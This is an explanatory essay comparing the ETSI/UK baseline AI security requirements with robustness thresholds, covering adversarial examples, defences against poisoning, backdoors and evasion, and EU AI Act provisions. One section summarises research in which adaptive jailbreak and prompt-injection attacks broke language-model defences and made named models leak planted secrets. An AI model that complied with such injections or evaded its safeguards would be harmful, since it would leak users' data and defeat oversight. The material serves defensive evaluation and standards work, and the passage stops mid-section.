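# ETSI's and the UK's baseline security requirements for AI, and the case for them over robustness metrics

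## Two ways to require security, and who writes Europe's AI standards

A baseline security requirement for artificial intelligence (AI) is a minimum practice that every organisation in its scope must follow, however its system scores in tests. Typical examples are training staff, writing down which attacks to expect, testing before release, keeping logs and patching flaws. The UK government published a set of such practices in January 2025 as a voluntary Code of Practice. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, issued its own version as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. Neither body set a minimum score that a model must reach under attack.

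A standard can also set a robustness threshold, which is a minimum measured result, such as requiring a classifier to get at least X% of its test inputs right under attack Y. To check a required practice, an assessor reads records such as the training register, the test reports and the threat model, which is the organisation's written assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and wants. To check a threshold, the assessor runs the test and compares the score with the required minimum. Good records show that the organisation did the work, but not how well the system withstands attack. A test score measures that only for the attack tested.

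EU law allows both approaches. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the basic law on European standards, defines a technical specification to include a product's required level of performance and the methods for testing it, as well as production methods and processes that affect the product's characteristics. The committees that write the standards therefore have a choice, which depends largely on how well anyone can measure security under attack.

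### Measuring resistance to attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong or unwanted output. Changing a few pixels in a photograph of a stop sign, too faintly for a person to notice, may lead a classifier to label it a speed limit sign. Researchers usually limit the size of the alteration and write this limit as ε. For images, ε is often the maximum change to the brightness of any one pixel.

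Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when a stated attack may alter them within a stated limit. For a model f, an attack A and n test inputs x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ:

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ f(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ], where ‖A(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The bracket equals 1 if the model labels the attacked input correctly and 0 otherwise. The condition on the right keeps each attacked input within distance ε of the original.

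Attack success rate measures the same experiment from the attacker's side, as the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. Testers of image classifiers usually calculate it only over inputs the model originally classified correctly. It is also a common measure for chatbots, where the attacker wants a forbidden answer and there is no single correct label.

Certified robustness rests on a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance of a given input, called the certified radius. The proof covers every attack within that distance, including those not yet invented. The share of test inputs that the model gets right with a certified radius of at least ε is a lower bound on its true worst-case accuracy for changes of size up to ε. The model's accuracy under any actual attack of that size is an upper bound, because a better attack may find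 errors that this one missed. The proof applies only to the kinds of change it assumes, so a certificate against small pixel changes gives no assurance about a sticker on a sign.

A classifier's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it. In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer tests a road-sign classifier on 1,000 images, and it gets 950 right without an attack. The manufacturer then runs a standard attack, an off-the-shelf program that may change each pixel only slightly, and the classifier gets 600 right. A tester who has studied the classifier's defence then writes an attack to get round it, known as an adaptive attack. With the same limit on pixel changes, the classifier gets only 200 right.

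| Test (invented figures) | Images right, of 1,000 | Accuracy | Attack success rate, of the 950 first right | Against a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 950 | 95% | – | – |
| Standard attack | 600 | 60% | about 37% | passes |
| Adaptive attack | 200 | 20% | about 79% | fails |

The classifier is the same in every row. The true worst-case figure could be below 20%, because a third tester might fool the classifier on more images. If a certification method could prove 120 of the images safe within the limit, the true figure would lie between 12% and 20%.

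A requirement of "50% robust accuracy" therefore means little until its authors have fixed several other things:

- the attack, or the set of attacks, that the tester runs;
- the limit on what the attack may change;
- the attacker's knowledge, from full access to the model and its defence down to the bare ability to send queries;
- the test data, including how many items there are (with 1,000 images and a score near 60%, sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way);
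- the computing budget, since an attack that may try ten thousand variations of an image will usually beat the same attack with ten.

The first item, the attack, is the hardest to specify. If the standard prescribes a fixed attack, developers can tune their models against it, and the score becomes a poorer measure of what a real adversary could do. If it calls for an adaptive attack, the score depends on the tester's skill, and two laboratories may reach different verdicts on the same product. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) describe this tension in AI testing generally, where independent laboratories must be able to get similar results from a test that also leaves room for rapidly changing techniques and threats. ETSI's 2021 survey of published defences found few that last.

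Bisconti and Galisai's second objection is that a standard for AI in general cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would have general standards prescribe processes, families of tests and forms of evidence, and leave the numbers to separate profiles for each sector. This would move the thresholds rather than remove them. In the road-sign example, a sector profile could settle whether 50% is high enough, but whoever writes it would still have to choose between the attack that gives 60% and the one that gives 20%.

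### ETSI, CEN and CENELEC

Three organisations write European standards. ETSI works on information and communication technology. OpenSSF's *European Standards Organizations (ESOs) Overview* describes CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, as covering a wide range of products, materials, services and processes, and CENELEC as covering the electrotechnical field. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. ETSI has its own committee for AI security, called Securing Artificial Intelligence.

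ETSI publishes several kinds of document whose names are easy to confuse. Its *Understanding standards* gives the purpose of each kind and the body that approves it.

| Document | Content | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Group Report (GR) | Information only | An Industry Specification Group, a working group that members can set up quickly for a new technology |
| Technical Report (TR) | Explanatory material | The technical committee that drafted it |
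| Technical Specification (TS) | Technical requirements that users need soon | The technical committee that drafted it |
| European Standard (EN) | A text for specifically European needs that national bodies must adopt as a national standard, or one that the Commission has requested | National standards organisations |

A European Standard has the longest approval process. ETSI's *Standards making process* explains that the national organisations hold a public enquiry and then cast weighted votes, at least 71% of which must be in favour. ETSI has published its work on AI security in all four forms. The survey of defences came out first as a group report and later as a technical report, and the baseline requirements began as a technical specification before becoming a European Standard. That last change means that many more parties have agreed to the text, but it isn't evidence that the requirements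 work better.

In a specification or standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI's drafting rules ban "must" except in quotations.

Even a European Standard has no special force in EU law unless it is a harmonised standard, meaning that one of the three organisations adopted it at the Commission's request for use with EU product legislation. The Commission checks whether the finished text satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

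Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, a high-risk system that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that the product does not comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, from an online edition of the Act, limits the presumption to the requirements that the standard covers, so each cited standard carries an annex that maps its clauses to the law. A standard that did not address adversarial examples would give a company no presumption on that point. Companies do not have to use the standard, but one that takes its own route has to prove that the route is adequate.

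This is why the choice between practices and thresholds matters so much in a harmonised standard. Where the law is vague, the standard comes close to determining what counts as enough. A system that meets the standard's clauses is presumed to comply with the law, whether those clauses require a process or a score.

The Commission sent its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC. The request covers ten areas and lists robustness and cybersecurity separately. ETSI (2025) acknowledged in a technical report on the Act that a standards body cannot decide on its own to publish a harmonised standard, and that its own AI security committee had started no work to answer the request. ETSI's experts may attend the relevant JTC 21 meetings, and JTC 21 may cite ETSI's documents. But following EN 304 223 does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

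These rules may change. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the one from 2012, which has struggled to keep up with fast-moving technologies, especially software (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the proposal would cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, let other standards organisations contribute and allow interim results to support conformity. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to it.

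### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

A harmonised security standard has to support the legal duty in Article 15, which applies to high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, as well as systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as some biometric ones. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*, online edition). *Recital 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's explanatory preamble, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose. The Act does not define that level further.

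Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It does not explicitly mention cybersecurity. Paragraph 3 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market under their own name, to declare accuracy levels and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use.

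Paragraph 4 covers robustness, in a different sense from the usual one in machine-learning research. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise within them or in their surroundings. Backup and fail-safe plans are among the suggested means. Systems that keep learning after release need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as inputs. Deliberate attacks are covered only in paragraph 5, under cybersecurity, so "robust accuracy" in a research paper corresponds mainly to the Act's cybersecurity duty. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions of performance.

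Paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for a list of attacks specific to AI:

- data poisoning, which is tampering with the training data;
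- model poisoning, or tampering with pre-trained components that go into the system;
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion;
- confidentiality attacks, which try to extract information from the model;
- attacks that exploit flaws in the model.

These are duties to have measures in place. The paragraph sets no level of success that the measures must reach, and the words "where appropriate" leave room for argument about which measures a given system needs.

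The European Commission's *Article 13* adds a wider duty to disclose. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and users can expect, along with any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Article 15 would not directly bind the invented road-sign classifier, because cars come under separate vehicle law, but suppose a high-risk biometric system had the same results. A provider that knew of both attacks could hardly publish the 60% result without the 20% result, because the instructions must also be complete and correct. If the provider had never commissioned an adaptive attack, it would have only the 60% result to publish. An authority could reply that such an attack was foreseeable, but Article 13 does not prescribe any particular test.

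The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left the wording of Articles 9, 13 and 15 unchanged but added a second way to meet the security duty. High-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, count as compliant with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they meet the conditions in that law.

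The AI Act sets no numerical threshold for security and leaves providers to set their own. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, and the tests must ensure compliance with Article 15 among other provisions. The maker of the biometric system could set a threshold of 50% under the standard attack, run the test and pass. An authority that thought this too lenient would have to argue that the threshold did not suit the system's purpose, with no figure in the Act to support the argument. A common figure, or at least a common test, could come from prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard that CEN and CENELEC are writing for Article 15(5).

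## 2019 to 2024: ETSI surveys the defences and finds few that last

ETSI began its work on AI security in October 2019 with an industry specification group founded by BT, Cadzow Communications, Huawei, Telefónica and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). ETSI gave the group three subjects: protecting AI from attack, countering attackers who use AI, and using AI to strengthen other defences (ETSI, 2019). In January 2020, the group appointed a chair from BT and vice-chairs from the NCSC and Huawei (ETSI, 2020).

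In the group's problem statement of December 2020, ETSI (2020) divided the life of a machine-learning system into eight stages, from acquiring data through training and testing to updates, and listed the threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability at each. It treated training as the most critical stage, because training fixes how the system will behave. It said that designing the model and building the software raised only the problems that all software has. ETSI described four kinds of attack: poisoning, evasion, backdoors and reverse engineering. It also cautioned that researchers had proposed many theoretical attacks, but that practical ones with a real motive and impact were less common.

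Because nobody can try every possible input, ETSI discussed adversarial testing, which searches for inputs that make a model fail, and formal verification, which tries to prove that the model stays within its specification. It expected that standardising both would be important for robustness, but it did not set a pass mark.

In December 2023 the group became a full technical committee. ETSI (2023) explained that it wanted to contribute directly to standardisation requests, possibly including one under the future AI Act. That request went to CEN and CENELEC instead, but as a committee the group could also issue technical specifications, such as the later baseline requirements.

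### Five attacks, two kinds of defence

The group's main work on defences is ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Mitigation Strategy Report* (2021), a survey of published research on protecting deep neural networks. The technical committee reissued it in July 2024 as *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024). The reissue kept the scope, the clause structure and the references on evasion, none of which is later than 2020. The survey covers five types of attack, and the table gives one defence that ETSI reviewed for each.

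| Attack | What the attacker does | One defence | Its limit, according to ETSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Adds or alters training data to make the model less accurate | Gradient shaping, which restrains the pull of unusual data during training | Does not stop strong, up-to-date attacks |
| Backdoor | Plants a hidden trigger in a model that otherwise behaves normally | Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs likely triggers and retrains the model | Assumes a small trigger, and fails when triggers vary in size |
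| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model misjudges it | Adversarial training | Gives a level of robustness too low for some applications |
| Model stealing | Copies the model's parameters or imitates it from its answers | PRADA, which flags unusual patterns of queries | Misses queries that resemble normal use |
| Data extraction | Infers what was in the training data | DP-SGD, which adds random noise during training | Costs large models much of their accuracy on complex data |

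ETSI sorted the defences by whether they change the model. Adversarial training does, because it alters the model's parameters. A detector that screens inputs before they reach the model does not, and ETSI called such defences "model-agnostic". The difference matters to a company that has bought a finished model and cannot retrain it, since only the model-agnostic defences are open to it. (The 2021 text names the other category at this point, evidently by a slip.)

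ETSI compared defences on model accuracy, computing overhead and robustness. It introduced these measures for poisoning and backdoors, but its comments on evasion use similar ones. For example, RONI, an early defence against poisoning, trains the model with and without each data point to find the harmful ones. That makes it very slow, and later methods also perform better. ETSI described the defences in terms such as "quite good" and "less effective", without figures that would let a reader rank them.

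### Defences against evasion

Adversarial training came out best among the practical defences. The developer generates adversarial examples, labels them correctly and adds them to the training data. In mathematical form, training looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss( f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ ) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change δ, within the limit ε, that increases the model's error most. The outer minimum adjusts the model to reduce that error. In practice a program can only approximate the inner maximum, so the result depends on how good the training attack is. ETSI found the best evidence for projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for the worst change in many small steps. Models trained this way resisted even some adaptive attacks fairly well. ETSI cautioned that the resulting robustness is not enough for some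 applications and that training takes several times longer, depending on the level of robustness wanted.

Regularisation is meant to make the model's output change slowly as its input changes. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′. An attacker who moves the input by at most ε can then move each class's score by at most L·ε. If the winning class leads by more than 2·L·ε, the label cannot change. However, keeping L small is difficult. Many methods only penalise large values of L during training, which does not guarantee a small L. Methods that enforce a bound make the model less accurate on complex tasks.

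Randomised smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee that small changes to an input will not alter a classifier's answer. The classifier labels many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most frequent label. Suppose that label wins a share p of the votes, with p above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Then no change of Euclidean length below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, this certified radius is about 0.32. The guarantee holds only with high probability because the classifier must estimate p from a finite number of copies.

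Gradient masking has fared worst. Many attacks use the model's gradient, which shows how the output responds to each small change in the input, and masking hides or scrambles it. Researchers soon learned to estimate the hidden gradient, so ETSI judged masking much less effective. Masking also makes robustness scores unreliable, because a masked model can score well against a standard gradient attack while remaining easy to fool. This is one possible cause of the gap between 60% and 20% in the road-sign example.

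Simpler defences clean up the input. In 2016 researchers proposed compressing images as JPEGs to remove an attacker's changes. By 2017 others had produced adversarial examples that survived compression, and in 2018 a new version of the defence varied the compression at random. ETSI reported that this version worked against two named attacks. Much of the survey's evidence for other defences is similar, showing that a defence succeeds on a few standard image collections against a short list of known attacks.

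ETSI also reviewed adversarial testing and formal verification as ways of evaluating a model. Formal verification supplies the proofs behind certified robustness. Complete verification methods raise no false alarms, but ETSI found that those based on logic solvers could handle only small networks. Incomplete methods use approximations and can handle networks of practical size, but they sometimes fail to certify a safe input. Probabilistic methods are efficient, but their results have a chance of being wrong.

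### Why so few defences last

ETSI concluded that most defences against evasion that are backed by experiments target very specific attacks and break easily once an attacker knows about them and adapts. It also concluded that defences with a formal guarantee resist a wider range of attacks, including some adaptive ones, but only within their threat model. If that model doesn't match real attacks well, these defences can be just as vulnerable as the others.

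The second problem is hard to avoid because the usual limits on pixel changes match human perception poorly. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left changes many pixel values, some of them a lot, yet a person sees the same picture. Like the sticker on the road sign, that shift falls outside a certificate for small pixel changes. A model trained to give the same answer despite small changes may also give the same answer when a small change alters what the picture shows.

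ETSI concluded that a defence that stops only standard attacks may be enough for some uses, because adaptive attacks take more effort and attackers will use them less often. This is reasonable, but it depends on who wants to attack the system. A film recommender may never face an attacker who studies its defences. Elsewhere in the survey, ETSI names spam filters and malware scanners as systems that attract attackers and face quickly changing attacks. A defence that fails against adaptive attacks will probably not last long in those systems.

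ETSI concluded that existing defences can lose effectiveness as attacks develop, while the approaches and the reasoning behind them remain. It added that most of the defences came from academic research and rest on assumptions that users need to check in practice. ETSI (2021) publicised the survey that May and also called for more research on automatic verification and on new defences.

The survey does not recommend how to write a standard, but its findings count against a rule that prescribes a particular defence. A rule requiring defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, would have been out of date within a year or so. A rule goes out of date more slowly if it requires an organisation to write down its threat model, test against it and update the system. The findings are less damaging to a robustness threshold, which leaves the choice of defence open, but they cast doubt on the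 score used to meet it.

### ETSI's own work on measurement

ETSI still supported measuring robustness. The 2021 survey called robustness evaluation "an essential primitive" and recommended alternating it with improvements to the model. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) described testing methods, including nineteen techniques for generating adversarial inputs, some of which require full knowledge of the model and others none.

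Testers also need to know when to stop. They can use a coverage metric, such as the share of a network's neurons that the test inputs activate. ETSI considered coverage insufficient when the purpose of testing is to make a network more robust, because coverage measures how much of the network the tests have exercised, not how well the network resists attack. ETSI suggested stopping when a robustness metric reaches a goal specified before testing, "e.g. as a robustness requirement". This goal is effectively a robustness threshold, though ETSI proposed no figure for it.

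The most informative of these metrics are also the hardest to compute. A model is locally robust around an input if no change within a set distance alters the label the model assigns, and a certified radius guarantees this. Global robustness, which a buyer would most like to know, requires the same for every valid input. ETSI warned that checking global robustness can be infeasible for large networks with complex inputs, and that calculating a network's Lipschitz constant may be too. Testers are then left with local results for the inputs they chose.

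A separate ETSI committee, responsible for testing methods, addressed similar topics in a February 2025 report. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, wrote the report with the University of Göttingen and the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, according to the institute's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*. *AI Testing; Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025) divides robustness into several properties, including stability when the data change, tolerance of missing values and resistance to deliberate attack. Testers assess resistance to attack by comparing accuracy on ordinary and adversarial inputs. The system counts as robust if its results stay within a "tolerance range", but the guidance on assessing robustness does not say how wide that range may be.

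### Image classifiers in 2025 and 2026

ETSI's 2021 survey said that making a model more robust takes more training time but does not reduce its accuracy. Newer results contradict the claim about accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust image classifiers with ordinary ones on unattacked images. Even the ten most robust models in each category were 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate than the median ordinary model. The gap has narrowed over the years, but on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it is still more than 13 points. A high robustness threshold could therefore force a manufacturer to sell a product that makes more mistakes in everyday use.

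Scores also still depend on the attack used. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Each classifier was tested on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with pixel changes limited to 4/255 of the full brightness range. One test used PGD with 100 steps and the other used AutoAttack, a fixed set of several attacks. The last column below applies the 50% threshold from the road-sign example.

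| Classifier | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Against a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen 2024, WRN-50-2 | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% | fails both |
| Debenedetti 2022, XCiT-M12 | 75.3% | 50.1% | 47.0% | passes PGD only |
| Peng 2023 | 74.6% | 51.9% | 49.6% | passes PGD only |
| Singh 2023, ConvNeXt-T | 73.4% | 55.1% | 50.1% | passes both |

AutoAttack lowered the scores of eleven such classifiers by a further 2.3 to 6.0 points. Four of them would pass a 50% threshold under PGD but fail it under AutoAttack, three by only four or five images out of 1,000, which is well within sampling error. These differences are much smaller than in the invented road-sign example, which suggests that standard tests now agree fairly well for well-studied classifiers under a fixed limit. But neither test was designed for the model it attacked, so an adaptive attacker might still do better.

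The agreement does not hold when the type of attack varies. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews research on robustness testing, cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, in which worst-case robustness across the attacks was below random guessing. It also cites evidence that TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, can cause gradient masking under some settings. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on which aspect of performance has to stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where it operates, so it is not a fixed property of the system. This supports Bisconti and Galisai's case for leaving thresholds to sector profiles.

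### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Defences for language models are weaker. The main concerns are jailbreaks, which get a model to give answers it should refuse, and prompt injections, which insert an attacker's instructions into the text that a model reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 well-known defences against adaptive human and automated attacks, and broke all of them fully or substantially. It argues that researchers commonly test new defences on fixed collections of old attacks, so evaluation is now worse than it was for image classifiers a decade ago. A standard that set a maximum attack success rate on such a collection would encourage this kind of testing.

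Automation also weakens ETSI's argument that adaptive attacks take too much effort to be common. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations in more than 20,000 attacks, using a language model that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds in response to the defender. Every defence that relied on the defending model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all since succeeded by newer models, leaked every planted secret.

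One defence did hold, in which ordinary program code checked each response before the user saw it. No secret got through in 15,000 attacks. If future attacks were like those in the test, the true leak rate would be below about 0.02% with 95% confidence, but that bound may not hold against attackers who adapt to the defence. Secrets are also easier to filter than most harms, because a program can search for a known password, while bad medical advice has no fixed wording to search for.

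The filter is what ETSI calls a model-agnostic defence. A standard that measured only the model's robustness would miss the filter's success, because the model could leak as readily as before while the filter kept the leak from reaching the user. ETSI limited its 2024 testing report to machine-learning components, but noted that testers also need to examine how these work with the rest of the system.

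## 2024 to 2025: the UK Code becomes a European Standard

EN 304 223 began as a British government draft. On 15 May 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a proposed code of practice in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* and invited comments until 9 August. DSIT based the draft on guidelines that the NCSC and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had issued in November 2023 with the backing of agencies from 18 countries. From the start, DSIT planned to take the finished code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard.

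DSIT argued that many firms did not know what security to ask for. In its survey of 350 UK businesses that used AI or were considering it, 47% had no security practices specific to AI and another 13% were unsure. A separate risk assessment found vulnerabilities at every stage of an AI system's life, and these were broadly similar across AI technologies. DSIT expected baseline requirements to reduce the number of attacks, but the research it summarised did not compare attacks on firms that follow such practices with attacks on firms that don't.

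DSIT also considered seven other measures. Four were guidance or publicity for different audiences. The others were regulation, a certification scheme, and a form for developers to tell customers how they had secured a product. DSIT dropped the form because of the burden on firms and possible legal liability. It wanted more evidence before regulating, and wanted industry to lead any certification scheme once countries had agreed on the requirements. None of the seven was a robustness threshold, so these documents do not show that DSIT considered and rejected one.

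### What respondents wanted

DSIT received 123 responses, which it summarised in its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard, 11% opposed it and 9% did not know. Of the about 13 opponents, some saw no need for a new standard, while others wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory immediately. DSIT declined, citing the support for its own plan.

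Respondents were less satisfied with the draft's level of detail. Of those who answered, 45% thought it was detailed enough and 32% thought it was not. DSIT called the 45% a majority, although it is less than half. DSIT kept the code general because it "did not want to make it prescriptive", and commissioned a separate implementation guide. A few respondents also asked for a certification scheme so that organisations could prove they followed the code.

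### From the draft to the Code

DSIT published the final *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025. DSIT had added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models, and removed fixed deadlines such as a review of training material every six months. Of the changes that matter most for robustness, some made the requirements stricter and others loosened them.

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Code, January 2025 |
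|---|---|---|
| Withstanding attack | No general provision | Required, with no measure |
| List of attackers' motives and routes | Required | Left to the guide |
| Safeguards on outputs that do not themselves use AI | Required | No equivalent; human oversight recommended |
| Red teaming, in which testers act as attackers | Recommended | No mention |
| Benchmarking | Recommended | No mention |
| Controls for the risks an operator has identified | Recommended | Required, taking account of cost and risk tolerance |
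| Logging | Recommended | Required |

DSIT explained that some respondents found the testing provisions too prescriptive, especially as no international framework for red teaming existed. It removed the benchmarking provision because it was too "high-level". It based the requirement to withstand attack on wording that a few respondents had proposed. The lack of an agreed method for red teaming is a measurement problem, but DSIT did not argue that robustness scores are unreliable.

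Dropping the provision on output safeguards looks unfortunate in hindsight, because the draft would have required safeguards like the output filter that worked in the 2026 experiment with planted secrets. DSIT rewrote that principle because some respondents had misunderstood it and others thought it too burdensome. An organisation can still install such a filter to control a risk it has identified, but no provision specifically requires one.

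### From the Code to EN 304 223

DSIT chose ETSI because industry has a large role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. In April 2025, less than three months after the Code, the text became a technical specification, TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The approval procedure for ETSI's European Standard of the same title, EN 304 223 (2025), ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted the standard on the last day. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

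The wording of the provisions did not change between the specification and the European Standard, and it differs little from the Code's. EN 304 223 still refers to "the voluntary Code", a phrase left over from the British text, when it explains one group of people in terms of what the Code expects of others.

TS 104 223 listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it, including a US government classification of attacks on machine learning and ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. EN 304 223 lists all 21 as background reading, so an organisation can conform to the European Standard without following any other document.

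The UK promised to update its Code to mirror the ETSI standard. In January 2026 techUK, a British technology trade association, reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that the update would come soon. In May 2026 the government's web page for the Code, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still listed no change since January 2025. The delay has little practical effect while the two texts are so similar.

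### Five phases and 72 provisions

EN 304 223 groups its 13 principles into five phases of a system's life. The principles are divided into 72 numbered provisions, which ETSI (2025) called "trackable principles" when it announced the technical specification. Forty-nine of the provisions contain at least one "shall", and the other 23 contain only a "should".

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With a "shall" | With only a "should" |
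|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4 | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5–9 | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The recommendations are concentrated in testing and monitoring, the activities most likely to reveal how a system performs. Only three of the ten provisions under those two principles contain a "shall". In the rest of the standard, 46 of 62 provisions do, including all six on the supply chain.

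ETSI assigns most duties to three kinds of organisation. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control who may use the data and keep it intact. One organisation can have several roles. If the manufacturer of the road-sign classifier sells it to a carmaker, the manufacturer is the developer and must document where any public training images came from. The carmaker is the system operator and must keep logs. Whoever controls the road-sign photographs is a data custodian and must check that the classifier's intended use suits the sensitivity of the data. Drivers are end-users, and the provisions mostly require the other parties to inform and protect them.

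### The road-sign classifier under EN 304 223

Provision 5.1.2-2 comes closest to a robustness requirement. It requires developers and system operators to ensure that systems are designed and built to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", unexpected inputs and system failure. ETSI does not specify the attacks, their strength or how often the system must withstand them. Even the best image classifiers in public rankings would fail if the provision covered every attack. If it is instead a requirement about design, a manufacturer could cite adversarial training as evidence of compliance, regardless of how well that training had worked.

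Other provisions let the organisations judge how much security is enough. Under provision 5.1.3-1.3, the carmaker must apply controls to the risks it has identified, but may consider the cost of those controls and its own tolerance for risk. Provision 5.1.3-4 recommends continuous monitoring and acknowledges that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite the controls.

Developers and operators must also analyse threats, and ETSI recommends that they cover attacks specific to AI. Its examples are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. Model inversion infers sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs, and membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in that data. The examples do not include evasion, the attack on the road-sign classifier, but the list is not exhaustive.

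The provisions on testing require a test but no particular result. As part of a security assessment, developers must test everything they release, and operators must test before deployment. ETSI only recommends that both use independent testers and that developers share their findings with operators. It also recommends that developers check that outputs do not help anyone reverse engineer the model or gain unintended influence over the system.

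An assessor who examined the classifier might see these records:

| Provision | Force | Record | Would it reveal the 20% result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2, withstanding attack | shall | Design document describing adversarial training | No |
| 5.1.3-1, threat analysis | shall | Threat model | No, but it might show that someone should test an adaptive attack |
| 5.1.3-1.3, controls | shall | Carmaker's decision on costs and risks | Only if the carmaker knows the result |
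| 5.1.3-2, unresolved threats | shall | Manufacturer's warning to the carmaker | Perhaps, if the manufacturer knows the result |
| 5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2, testing | shall | Two test reports | Only if a tester ran the adaptive attack |
| 5.2.5-2.1, independent testers | should | Outside laboratory's report | More likely, depending on the laboratory's instructions |
| 5.4.1-2, retesting after major updates | should | New test report | Only if a tester ran the adaptive attack |

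A manufacturer that ran only the standard attack could present a complete file with the 60% result. A second manufacturer with an identical classifier might hire a specialist, discover the 20% result and warn the carmaker. The carmaker could then add a control, such as comparing each sign with a map of speed limits, and accept the remaining risk. The second manufacturer's file would also be complete, so an assessor could pass both manufacturers even though the second did better security work.

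A 50% threshold with no specified attack would be worse, because the first manufacturer would pass and the second would fail for having tested more thoroughly. EN 304 223 at least does not penalise the second manufacturer's honesty, but it does little to make the first one test more thoroughly. The duty to report unresolved threats applies only to identified threats, so a developer that avoids difficult tests has less to report.

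Updates create a similar gap. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the classifier on new signs and accidentally weakens its defence. ETSI only recommends treating a major update as a new version and testing it again. An assessor could argue that 5.2.5-1 requires developers to test every model they release, including updated ones. Even on that reading, the manufacturer could repeat the old attack as its test.

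### How an assessor checks conformity

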